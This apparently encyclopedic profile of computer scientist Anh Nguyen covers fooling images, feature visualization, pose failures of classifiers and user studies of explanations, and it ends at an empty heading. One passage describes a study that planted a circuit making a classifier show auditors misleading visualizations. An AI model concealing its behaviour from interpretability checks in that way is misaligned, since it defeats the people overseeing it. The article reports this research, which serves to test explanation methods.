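# Anh (Totti) Nguyen: Career and Research from the University of Wyoming to Auburn University

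## Education, posts, grants and honors

Anh Nguyen, who also goes by Anh Totti Nguyen, is an associate professor of computer science and software engineering at Auburn University in Alabama. He studies how computer vision systems fail and how to explain their decisions to the people who use them. His best-known result comes from his doctoral studies at the University of Wyoming. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that the leading image-recognition programs of the time would identify familiar objects, with near certainty, in images that are meaningless to people. For example, a pattern of yellow and black horizontal lines was labeled a school bus (Auburn Engineering, 2018). At Auburn he has since studied how vision systems handle objects in unusual poses, tested explanations on users, and worked on models that answer questions about images.

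He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Assumption University, then a master's and a doctorate in the same subject at Wyoming, according to his directory page, Auburn Engineering's *Anh Nguyen*. He started outside AI, with a 2014 thesis, evidently his master's, on 3DTouch, a wearable device for controlling three-dimensional software. The thesis is listed in ProQuest, a database of dissertations and papers. His 2017 doctoral dissertation was *AI Neuroscience: Visualizing and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. The comparison in the title is fairly literal, because he looked for the images that excite single units of an artificial network, much as a neuroscientist looks for what makes a single brain cell fire. Auburn hired him as an assistant professor that fall. It promoted him to associate professor with tenure in 2024, as Bader (2024) reported on April 8 in *Auburn Engineering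 faculty named to 2024 promotion, tenure list*.

### What a classifier computes

A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a connection strength, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after turning negative totals into zero. With images, the pixels go into the lowest layer and each layer passes its output to the next, as Neuroscience News' *Peering into Neural Networks* describes for general readers. A training program starts with random connection strengths. It then runs example images through the network, compares the output with the right answers and adjusts every strength slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps millions of times. The trained network works, but its knowledge is stored in millions of numbers that no one wrote and no one can simply read,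 which is why there is a field devoted to explaining such networks.

An image classifier is a network that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs used in much of the work in this area, has a standard list of 1,000 classes, including school buses and starfish. The network's last layer produces one score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all of them. If there are only three classes, and an image scores 5 for "bus," 2 for "taxi" and 1 for "bee," softmax gives "bus" about 94%, which is called the classifier's confidence.

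The percentages must add up to 100, and the usual list has no entry for "none of these," so even television static is scored as some mixture of the thousand classes. Confidence also depends only on the gaps between scores. If all three scores in the example fell by 50, "bus" would still get 94%, despite far weaker evidence for every class. A high percentage therefore means that one class beat the others on the list, even if the image doesn't look like a bus.

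### The Evolving AI Lab

Nguyen's sole doctoral adviser was Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who came to the field from philosophy. Clune later helped found Uber's AI laboratory, led a research team at OpenAI and advised DeepMind. He is now a professor at the University of British Columbia, holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at the Vector Institute in Toronto, and is a co-founder of Recursive, a company that aims to build self-improving AI.

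He started the Evolving Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at Wyoming in January 2013. When the Associated Press (2014) visited the following year, the lab had five doctoral students, two master's students, two undergraduates and a Laramie High School student. A screen there showed galloping virtual creatures made of blocks. They had begun as blobs that barely wiggled, and over many generations had come to look something like horses or giraffes.

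The method imitates Darwinian evolution. The programmer sets a goal, such as traveling far, and starts with a population of random designs, each encoded as a string of artificial genes. The computer scores every design against the goal, keeps the better ones, copies them with random mutations and repeats the process. Clune told the Associated Press that the programmer can press "go" at night and look at the outcome in the morning. He thought evolution could find designs that no engineer would think of, and hoped it would produce robots that could go into fires in place of people.

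Research on walking creatures is closer to image recognition than it seems, because the controller that moves their legs is usually a neural network. Downtown Publications (2017) quotes Clune describing his job as making "computational models of brains called neural networks." The lab's largest early grant, $507,465 from the National Science Foundation (NSF), was for evolving the brains of simulated robots, which researchers could then copy into real ones, according to SweetwaterNOW's *UW’s Jeff Clune Receives Prestigious NSF Award to Evolve Artificially Intelligent Robots*. Clune also had a more personal motive, telling the Associated Press that "the best way to understand my own brain was to build one." Someone with that aim was likely to take an interest when networks trained on photographs began to approach human accuracy.

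Another reason was technical. Artificial evolution needs a score, and for many goals nobody knows how to write one. Distance walked is easy to measure, but resemblance to a starfish is hard to score unless a trained classifier judges it and its confidence serves as the score. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune built such a system in a project called Innovation Engines, in which a deep neural network rated evolving pictures and the best-rated ones survived. Some of the results resemble their targets. Others, the fooling images that made Nguyen known, score highly but look like nothing recognizable.

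Money and computing power also shaped the work. In *Harnessing the Caffe Framework for Deep Visualization*, an interview published by the chip maker NVIDIA, Clune, Nguyen and Yosinski named speed as their biggest problem. Training AlexNet, a standard image classifier at the time, took them nearly six days, while the Chinese company Baidu could do it in under nine hours. That may be part of why the lab's deep-learning papers focused on understanding networks rather than building bigger ones. Clune's group could download a network that someone else had trained and use its own computing time to study how the network worked.

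### Yosinski and Dosovitskiy

Two other co-authors recur on the Wyoming papers, though neither was based there. Jason Yosinski was a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, where Clune had been a postdoctoral fellow, and the two had published together since 2011, at first on evolving gaits for walking robots. He later worked at the startup Geometric Intelligence and at Uber AI Labs, according to The Org's *Jason Yosinski*. He has appeared on the podcast Venturing into Sustainability as co-founder and chief technology officer of Windscape AI, which uses cheap pressure sensors and machine learning to help wind turbines run better.

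Alexey Dosovitskiy trained as a mathematician at Moscow State University and then joined Thomas Brox's computer vision group at the University of Freiburg in Germany, according to EML Munich's *Alexey Dosovitskiy*. Nguyen's later Wyoming papers depend on networks that generate images, and Dosovitskiy brought his experience with such networks to the collaboration. At Google, he later led the development of the Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Many of the vision-language models that Nguyen now tests use a descendant of it to process images. Dosovitskiy is now a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, according to HumanX's *Alexey Dosovitskiy*. This is also Clune's company, so two of Nguyen's three closest collaborators from those years are now trying to automate AI research.

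### Two federal grants and a children's club

Nguyen's grants at Auburn follow from his work on fooling images, which showed how badly classifiers can fail. They fund research into when classifiers fail and how to address those failures.

The first of the two grants, $175,000 from an NSF program that helps computer scientists begin a research career, was for finding failures in AI vision systems. Anthony (2019), in *Auburn Engineering researcher developing 3-D framework to test AI algorithms*, introduced the project with a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot drove into a white tractor-trailer that its software had not distinguished from a bright sky. Earlier test methods worked on flat images and produced inputs unlike anything a camera in the street would record. Nguyen proposed building more realistic scenes in a 3-D graphics engine, where a search program varies the lighting,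 the background, and the shape and surface of each object until the vision system makes a mistake. The tester then knows which lighting and background caused the failure, which is not clear from a picture full of altered pixels. Nguyen also wanted the project to produce explanations, and told Anthony that they were crucial for users' trust and for complying with the law.

In 2022 the NSF gave Nguyen a CAREER award, its most prestigious grant for junior faculty. It provided $460,736 over five years for "Harnessing external knowledge to improve computer vision robustness, explainability, and user accuracy." The project focused on edge cases, scenes unlike anything in a system's training data. An ordinary classifier processes such a scene in a single pass through its layers, using only what it learned in training. Nguyen planned to have the classifier search large collections of text and images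 for relevant facts and combine them before deciding, which he compared to the way people deliberate. He told McAdory (2022), in *AI research leads CSSE assistant professor to NSF CAREER Award*, that he also wanted users to see how a system had reached its conclusion so that they could debug it and work with it.

The project's title ends with "user accuracy," which most naturally means how often the person working with a classifier is right. An explanation can sound convincing without improving user accuracy, and can even lower it. Much of Nguyen's Auburn research concerns the difference between user accuracy and the classifier's own accuracy, which is how often the classifier is right.

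CAREER awards require a plan for teaching as well as research, and Nguyen's included a new university course, public videos and what he hoped would be the first AI club in Alabama for children from kindergarten to sixth grade. *Professor in computer science and software engineering uses after-school program to introduce* (McAdory, 2023) reports that by February 28, 2023, eleven months after the award became public, almost 20 children were meeting at the club for an hour every Thursday. They programmed small hand-held robots to get through a maze or roll toward a light. This was mostly robotics, but the weekly challenges also had them train systems to recognize objects and their owners' faces, a simple form of image classification. Nguyen would have known the format from Wyoming, where Clune ran a weekly robotics club in Laramie for about 20 older pupils from 2013 to 2019 and left much of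 the leadership and curriculum to his doctoral students.

### Awards, titles and namesakes

Most of Nguyen's paper awards date from Wyoming, and the curriculum vitae of Clune, who shared them as co-author, lists them most fully. The fooling paper was among the 3% of submissions chosen for a talk at the 2015 Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition conference, where it also won the $3,000 Community Top Paper prize. A video about the paper won two prizes at an AI conference that year, and Nguyen received the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's Best Student Video award for it in 2016. *Innovation Engines* won a best-paper award at the main conference on evolutionary computation in 2015. In 2016, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, on the different kinds of image that can excite the same unit, won a best-paper award at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine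 Learning.

The University of Wyoming gave Nguyen its Outstanding Dissertation award for 2018, worth $3,000. He also held an excellence fellowship there, which Clune lists as $225,000 for 2015 to 2020. Nguyen left for Auburn in 2017, so he presumably received only part of it.

In December 2025, his Auburn Engineering directory page, *Anh Nguyen*, listed him as CSSE Faculty Achievement Fellow (CSSE is his department). By September 2026 the page listed him only as an associate professor, which suggests that the fellowship's term had ended.

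Auburn's engineering college awarded a Ginn Faculty Achievement Fellowship in 2024 to Tin Nguyen, who directs the university's bioinformatics laboratory, not to Anh Nguyen (McAdory, 2024, *Four Auburn Engineering faculty members named Ginn Faculty Achievement Fellows*). The two are easy to confuse because both are associate professors in the same department and both won CAREER awards in 2022. One of Anh Nguyen's doctoral students is also named Tin Nguyen. Another Anh Nguyen works in computer science at the University of Liverpool, and that researcher's papers can appear in the Auburn researcher's automatically compiled publication lists.

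## Research at Wyoming: fooling images and pictures of what networks detect

In most of his Wyoming papers, Nguyen and his collaborators chose a unit in a trained network and searched for an image that made it respond strongly. In 2014 the search produced nonsense images that classifiers labeled with near certainty. By 2016 they had changed the search to produce images that looked almost like photographs, hoping to learn what each unit detects. Researchers still disagree about how far such images can be trusted.

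### Evolving images against a classifier

Nguyen and colleagues produced the fooling images by accident; they had hoped that evolution would produce recognizable pictures. They used two existing trained classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits, was trained on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 digit images, and had an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and its first choice among the 1,000 classes was wrong 42.6% of the time. Better networks already existed, but AlexNet was well known and free to download.

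The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best image found so far for each class. In each round the program picks one of these images at random, mutates it and runs the result through the classifier, which returns a confidence score for every class. The mutated image replaces the stored image in any class where it scores higher. A descendant of the best "starfish" image can therefore become the best "baseball."

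The effect of a mutation depends on how the program stores the image. The direct encoding stores each pixel separately, as one gray value for a digit image or three color values for an ImageNet image. The image starts as random noise, and mutations change the values independently. The indirect encoding stores a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so one mutation can change the whole picture. If the network applies a sine function to the vertical position, for example, the picture gets horizontal stripes. People had already bred recognizable pictures with this encoding on a website called PicBreeder, and AlexNet's labels for them were often close to the breeders' own. So if evolution failed to find recognizable images, the encoding was not the cause.

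On digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. ImageNet was harder. The direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although in 45 classes it produced static that AlexNet labeled with at least 99% confidence. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it classifies correctly is 86.7%, so a high score did not show that an image was a real photograph.

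The team also tried gradient ascent, which uses the connection strengths inside the network, whereas evolution needs only the classifier's scores. Backpropagation, the calculation used in training to find how to adjust each connection, can also be used to find how to adjust each pixel to raise the score of a chosen class. The program adjusts all the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats. This produced a third kind of mostly unrecognizable image, again classified with 99.99% confidence.

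Many of the images also fooled networks they had not been evolved on. When the team trained two copies of AlexNet from different random starting points, about 64% of the images evolved on one copy got the same top label from the other. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a quite different design, the figure was around 20%. When the team averaged the confidences of three networks, evolution still produced images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes.

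### Retraining with a class for nonsense

Adding a class for fooling images and retraining the digit classifier did not stop new images from fooling it. The team trained 15 successive networks, each trained partly on images that had fooled the earlier ones. The median confidence for newly evolved images fell into the 70s twice but was back at 99.15% for the last network, when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

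The team retrained the ImageNet network with a new class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class has. The median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But when the team ran 70 recognizable PicBreeder images through the retrained network, it put 45 of them in the new class. It had learned to detect the visual style of the indirect encoding, whether or not the picture showed anything, which is much narrower than learning to reject nonsense. There is therefore little reason to expect the retraining to protect against static or images made by gradient ascent.

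### How fooling images differ from adversarial examples

A year earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reported a different failure in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They calculated a hardly perceptible change to a photograph that made a network misclassify it. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different images. A fooling image, by contrast, need not start from a photograph, and the classifier identifies an object in it where people see none.

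Papers differ on whether fooling images are adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) counts them as one kind, while *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) limits the term to small changes to natural inputs, which excludes them. Nguyen and colleagues distinguished the two partly because their results surprised them. If tiny changes can switch a label, their evolutionary algorithm might have found nearly identical images for all 1,000 classes. Instead, the images were very diverse, and many contained features of their target class, such as orange on blue for a starfish or red stitching on white for a baseball.

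### Why the classifiers were so confident

The team's explanation is that a classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x, but not p(x), how likely such an image is to occur. Training draws boundaries between the classes, and the region classified as starfish can extend far beyond any real photograph of a starfish. Evolution can produce images deep in that region because they need only the features that distinguish one class from the others. Yosinski told ScienceBlog, in *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns*, that the networks had learned to distinguish fire trucks from everything else on the list, but not what it would take to draw one. A model that also estimated p(x) could lower its confidence on unusual images, but in 2014 no such model worked well on images as varied as ImageNet's.

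*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy from the same month, attributed these errors to linearity. Networks behave roughly like weighted sums, so small changes to an image's many inputs can add up. AlexNet takes about 155,000 numbers per image. If each has a weight of 0.01 in size and is shifted by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 15, enough for softmax to turn a tie between two classes into near certainty.

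This account predicts that nonsense inputs, which the paper calls "rubbish class" examples, are easy to find and that a model need not be deep to be fooled by them. Both predictions held up. One network assigned some class a probability above 50% on 98.35% of random noise samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. A softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, made the same mistake on 59.8% of them. This counts against reading the fooling paper's title as a verdict on deep networks in particular. It is less damaging to that paper's explanation, which is that nothing in training prevents unjustified confidence over large regions of possible inputs. Nguyen and colleagues cite the linearity paper as support, and linearity helps explain why the scores in those regions are so high.

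Later findings have challenged the linear account, at least for small perturbations. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) constructed two classes of images that a linear classifier separates perfectly and for which adversarial examples do not exist, so linearity alone cannot be sufficient to produce them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are unusually nonlinear along adversarial directions. Neither result directly concerns rubbish images.

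Another objection is that the images may be less meaningless than claimed. For *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, researchers showed 200 people 48 of the evolved images, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken from another image, and asked which one AlexNet had chosen. People could often tell. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the significance of this result. In its experiments the agreement was weak, and it dropped to near chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and alternative labels. Colors alone had allowed some educated guessing. The original paper had already granted that people can often see why an image got its label once they know the label. It claimed that nobody would come up with "starfish" unprompted, which a choice between two labels doesn't test.

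AlexNet is now obsolete, but misplaced confidence has persisted in newer models. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, vision-language models from 2023 and 2024, on increasingly corrupted images. In its illustrated example, the stated confidence fell as the image got worse, but not by enough. Those models have since been superseded too, and the confidence a model states in words differs from a softmax percentage.

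### From pixels to codes

Gradient ascent toward a class is one case of activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009. If a(x) is the response of a unit to an image x, the task is to find the x that maximizes a(x). The unit can be anywhere in the network, so researchers can use the method to study what the hidden layers detect. They could also collect the real photographs that activate the unit most, but a photograph of a lawn mower on grass doesn't show whether the unit responds to the mower or the grass.

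Plain activation maximization doesn't help show what a network detects, because it tends to produce fooling images. Hardly any of the possible images look like photographs. The search also changes every pixel separately, and it can raise the response more easily by scattering small fragments around the image than by assembling one coherent object. Researchers tried penalizing extreme pixels or blurring the image at every step. This removed the static, but an image for "bell pepper" might still show pieces of several peppers. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, started the search from averages of similar training photographs, with somewhat better results. In the acknowledgments, they thanked Dosovitskiy for discussions, and by May 2016 he was their co-author.

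Dosovitskiy brought a set of generator networks that he and Thomas Brox had already trained and published. The one that worked best takes 4,096 numbers, the activity of one layer in CaffeNet (a close copy of AlexNet), and reconstructs the photograph that caused that activity. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained it to match the photograph's pixels and its features inside CaffeNet, and to produce images that another network could not distinguish from real ones.

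Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, connected this generator to the network under study. The generator turns a code into an image, the network under study responds to the image, and backpropagation through both networks shows how each of the code's 4,096 numbers should change. The connection strengths in both networks stay fixed. Each number affects pixels across the picture, so the pixels change together and the search stays among images the generator can draw. The team also kept each number within a range typical of real photographs, which improved the results substantially.

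The pictures, such as a single table lamp or a whole bird with plausible colors, looked almost real. They also led Nguyen to revise an earlier conclusion. In 2014 his team had noticed that fooling images often repeat a motif, and that erasing some of the copies slightly lowers the network's confidence. They took this as a sign that networks learn parts of objects rather than their overall structure. The 2016 paper reported "a great amount of fine detail and global structure" even at the output layer. Yet Nguyen still told a Swiss magazine in 2018 that extra legs make a network more certain that a zebra is a zebra, as Anthony (2018) relates in *Auburn researcher shows how artificial intelligence can be fooled*. The two findings are compatible, since a unit can respond strongly to a complete zebra without responding less to one with a fifth leg.

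### Plug & Play Generative Networks

The generator method's weakness was that its pictures for a given class were all much alike. For "cardoon," a thistle-like plant, it kept producing a close-up of the flower on a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) tried to get more variety in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. Dosovitskiy and Yosinski were co-authors again, joined by Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. Most of the work was done at Geometric Intelligence, the startup that Uber bought to create its AI labs, so the paper's connection to Wyoming is mainly through affiliation.

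Their approach goes back to the explanation for fooling images. The probability of an image and a label together is p(x) times p(y|x). A classifier supplies only the second factor, and a search that follows it alone ends in nonsense. Plug & Play adds an estimate of the first, working on codes rather than pixels. If hₜ is the code at step t, the next code is:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ε₁ [R(hₜ) − hₜ] + ε₂ ∂log C(G(hₜ))/∂hₜ + N(0, ε₃²)

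G is the generator, and C is the classifier's confidence in the chosen class. R is a reconstruction of the code. In the best version, the generator produces an image from the code, and CaffeNet's lower layers turn that image back into a code. The first bracket therefore points from the current code toward one more typical of real images. The next term points toward higher confidence in the class. The last term is random noise, which keeps the search moving among different images. The three ε values scale these terms, and the team preferred 0.00001, 1 and 10⁻¹⁷.

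Take one step for "volcano," following a single entry of the code with invented numbers:

1. The entry stands at 2. The generator draws an image from the whole code.
2. The encoder converts that image back into a code, in which the same entry is 1.6. The first term is 0.00001 × (1.6 − 2), or −0.000004.
3. The classifier processes the image and gives a confidence for "volcano." Backpropagation shows that the logarithm of this confidence rises by 0.03 for each unit of increase in the entry, so the second term is +0.03.
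4. The program adds the noise, here too small to matter. The entry becomes 2.029996.

The other 4,095 entries change in the same step, and a typical run has 200 steps. The pull toward realism is weak, but without it the search stayed stuck on one picture, and when the team made it too strong, the images drifted away from the class. One likely reason a weak pull matters is that the second term shrinks toward zero as the confidence approaches 100%.

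By the paper's own measures, the images were good for their time but well short of photographs. A separate Google classifier assigned 59.6% of them to the intended class, compared with 76.1% of real ImageNet photographs and 10.1% of the smaller images from an earlier generator, AC-GAN. This result probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because Plug & Play searches for images that one classifier scores highly, and the fooling paper had shown that such scores partly carry over to other classifiers.

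The name refers to the replaceable classifier. With a network trained on scenes, the same generator drew hotel rooms and alleys, which were not among the generator's training classes. With an image-captioning network supplied by Jeff Donahue, it became an early text-to-image system, though some captions again produced fooling images, which scored high but were unrecognizable. The method is now obsolete for making pictures, but its use for studying networks has lasted longer and drawn more criticism.

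### The generator or the unit?

If a generator can draw only natural-looking things, a natural-looking picture may reveal more about the generator than about the unit. To test this, Nguyen's 2016 team trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered images. One classifier's altered images were cut into quarters and shuffled, another's had swapped color channels, and the third's were blurred. The team used the same generator for all three. Its pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colors and washed-out detail, so these properties must have come from the classifiers.

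This is good evidence, but only for a limited claim, because drawing those three distortions doesn't mean the generator can draw whatever a unit might detect. It did badly on human and animal faces, and the pictures got worse as the network under study became less like CaffeNet. The team also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, because it had found no correlation between how strongly a picture excites a unit and how recognizable the picture is. In a later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune acknowledged that a powerful generator may raise the risk of misleading pictures.

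In the survey's best example of the method's value, Nguyen's group searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch," and got branches with no birds. They then used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. Similarly, the preferred "videos" for a network that recognizes human activities were unrelated frames, and shuffling the frames of real videos made little difference to its answers. In both cases, the generated images suggested a flaw, and a test on real images confirmed it. Neuroscientists have also used the technique. One team applied it to neurons in living macaques and obtained images resembling monkeys and human nurses that the animals often met.

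Other researchers tested whether such pictures inform people. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) used synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method, which has no generator. Participants studied images that strongly excite a unit, then judged which of two new photographs would excite it more. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With real photographs, a simpler alternative, they were significantly more accurate, and also faster and more confident.

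The most thorough criticism comes from Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*. They added a small circuit to an image classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic visualization and switches a unit's behavior accordingly. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs could then have a donut as its visualization, which would deceive an auditor who relied on the pictures. The classifier's accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Because such sabotage may be rare, they also examined an unmodified network. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the activity caused by a class's visualization was no more similar to the activity caused by photographs of that class than to the activity caused by photographs of other classes.

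Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit. The image that excites a unit most shows where the unit's response peaks, but very different functions can peak at the same place. Without strong knowledge of the network, then, nobody can guarantee predictions about the unit's response to other images. Visualizations may still be useful in practice, and Borowski's participants did predict better than chance. Both studies tested Olah's images rather than Nguyen's. Plug & Play samples many high-scoring images instead of a single peak, which gives somewhat more information overall but still gives little information about weak or middling responses. Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, which is roughly how Nguyen's group had handled the missing bird.

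Activation maximization remains in use. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied it to vision transformers as well as older networks. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends it to features inside diffusion models, which displaced methods like Plug & Play. *VITAL* (2025) looks for an image whose pattern of activity inside the network matches that of real images, rather than one that produces the largest possible response.

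The old objection also applies to newer, related methods. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose concepts that a unit might detect and a text-to-image model to draw them, so it can miss a concept that the image model fails to draw, such as "weighted axis." It also includes a check much like the Photoshop one, in which a generative model edited a volcano or a steam train out of an image and the corresponding unit's response fell to almost nothing. The editing sometimes leaves the object in place or adds artifacts, which makes it hard to tell whether the proposed label or the edit was at fault.

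## Research at Auburn: unusual poses, explanations tested on people, and what vision-language models miss

The fooling images from Wyoming were pictures that no camera would record. At Auburn, Nguyen turned to failures on familiar objects.

### Turning a school bus over

A classifier that recognizes a school bus from the front may fail when the bus lies on its side. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) measured how often this happens. The team, which included Nguyen, bought about 100 3-D models and kept the 30 most realistic, each from an ImageNet class that matters in traffic, such as cabs and traffic lights. A 3-D renderer turned each model into a picture on a plain background. Six numbers set the pose, three for the object's position and three for its rotation.

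The team first rendered each object in 36 ordinary views. Google's Inception-v3 classifier got 83.23% of these right, compared with 77.45% of real ImageNet photographs, so poor graphics can't explain its later errors. When the program chose positions and rotations at random, the classifier's accuracy for the median object was only 3.09%. Changing the lighting made little difference.

The random poses include objects far from the camera, objects partly outside the frame, and orientations rarely seen in traffic, such as an upside-down bus, so the remaining 97% doesn't measure how often the classifier would fail on the road. The classifier's confidence was also usually low when it was wrong, typically 21%, compared with 41% when it was right. Still, it gave the median object 240 different wrong labels with at least 70% confidence.

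A second test is more worrying because it started from poses that the classifier got right. The team changed one of the six numbers at a time and looked for the smallest change that caused an error. Tipping the object by about 8 degrees, turning it by about 10, or shifting it sideways by 2 pixels was typically enough.

The program could also steer an object toward a particular wrong label. If R(w) is the picture rendered from pose w, and fₜ is the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong class t, the task is to find

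w* = argmax fₜ(R(w)),

the pose that makes this confidence as high as possible. This is close to activation maximization, except that the search can change only six numbers and not every pixel. Standard renderers don't allow backpropagation, so the program raised and lowered each number slightly, rendered the picture again and worked out which way to move. In the median case it reached the target label in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places the study on the boundary between adversarial attacks and ordinary failures on unfamiliar inputs, and describes an attacker who knows the network's internals. Most of the results needed much less than that, since random guessing was enough to find errors almost everywhere.

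The errors carried over to other networks. The team took 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and ran them through two more ImageNet classifiers. The median error rate was 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50. AlexNet was already wrong on 99.67% of random poses, so these figures are evidence of a weakness the networks share more than of anything special about these poses. The wrong labels usually differed from Inception-v3's, matching in only 10.1% of AlexNet's errors and 27.7% of ResNet-50's. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs, got 75.5% of the poses wrong.

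Alcorn and colleagues added pictures of the 30 objects in strange poses to AlexNet's training set, and its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned what those 30 models look like from all sides, but hardly anything about rotation in general. Similarly, when the Wyoming team retrained a network on fooling images, it learned to detect their style. The test was hard because there was only one model per class, and the researchers allowed that many more 3-D objects might help, but they thought that building 3-D information into networks was more promising. They also suspected that the photographs contributed to the problem, because people tend to photograph objects such as buses upright.

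### Heatmaps and similar photographs

Failures like these do less harm if the person using the classifier notices them. A common aid is the attribution map, a heatmap of the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. By 2021 researchers had published many ways to compute these maps but had rarely tested whether they help people classify images. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. The first Nguyen is Giang Nguyen, who later earned his doctorate under Anh Nguyen.

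The study had 320 lay participants, recruited online, and 11 experts. Each saw an image, the label that a ResNet-34 classifier had given it and the classifier's confidence, and had to decide whether the label was right. Some saw nothing else. Others also saw one of these:

- a heatmap from GradCAM, which is computed from the network's last convolutional layer
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the few pixels that best preserve the classifier's confidence
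- a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most prominent object and ignores the classifier altogether
- the three training images of the predicted class that the network represents most similarly to the input

Half the lay participants judged everyday ImageNet pictures and half judged 120 breeds of dog. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the images in each pool, half of those because the researchers had altered them to fool it. Average accuracy per user was as follows:

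| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Prominent-object heatmap | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

The similar images worked best on ImageNet. In one case, the classifier mistook a bee eater for a lorikeet. The heatmap only highlighted the bird, but three photographs of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked. I think the most damaging result for heatmaps is that the differences among the three kinds were not statistically significant, although one kind contains no information about the classifier.

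With dogs the pattern reversed, and users who saw similar images or Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score. Three photographs of a mountain dog look like good evidence to someone who can't tell it from a Gordon setter. The harm seems to come mainly from the altered pictures, where explanations tended to make people accept the classifier's mistakes. When Giang Nguyen and colleagues left those pictures out and weighted the rest by how often each kind of image occurs, users with similar images reached 82.88% on dogs. The classifier alone, with its label accepted whenever its confidence was high enough, reached 81.14%. Users with heatmaps or only confidence scores did worse than the classifier alone. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, heatmaps helped. The classifier alone reached 80.79%, people with confidence scores 84.79%, and people with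 heatmaps up to 88.77%.

Researchers had usually graded heatmaps automatically. The Pointing Game, for example, counts a heatmap as correct if its hottest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Another score measures how much the heatmap and the box overlap. The correlation between three such scores and users' accuracy was never higher than r = 0.22, so the scores accounted for at most about 5% of the variation. Users need to know a dog's breed, which a box around the dog doesn't show. *AttributionLab* (2023) adds that a network may rely on something other than the object, in which case a heatmap that highlights the object is wrong even though it looks right. The correlations cover only images that the classifier had labeled correctly, so they don't show whether the scores predict how well people catch mistakes.

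The experts' results showed the same pattern, 76.67% with similar images and 68.00% with GradCAM, but this is weak evidence because one group had six people and the other had five. The study also tested only two attribution methods in full. The team had dropped three others after a pilot because their maps were too noisy.

### Explaining before answering

In the Auburn dissertation *Transforming the black-box decision-making of AI models into explain-then-answer processes* (2025), Giang Nguyen rebuilt image classifiers and large language models to produce an explanation before an answer. A heatmap, by contrast, is produced after the classifier has decided and doesn't affect the label. Nguyen argues that explaining first need not reduce accuracy and gives users some control over what the system does. Nguyen motivates the work by calling AI perhaps the foremost threat to civilization, and presents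 traceable reasoning as a way for people to keep working with systems more capable than themselves.

Giving an explanation before an answer doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it. A user can test this by editing the explanation and seeing whether the answer changes. Even when it does, people may trust the explanation too much. In *HoT: Highlighted Chain of Thought* (2025), Tin Nguyen, Anh Nguyen and colleagues had language models highlight the facts in a question that their answers relied on. The highlights helped people recognize correct answers but also made them more likely to believe wrong ones, much as with the dogs.

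### Two circles and a subway map

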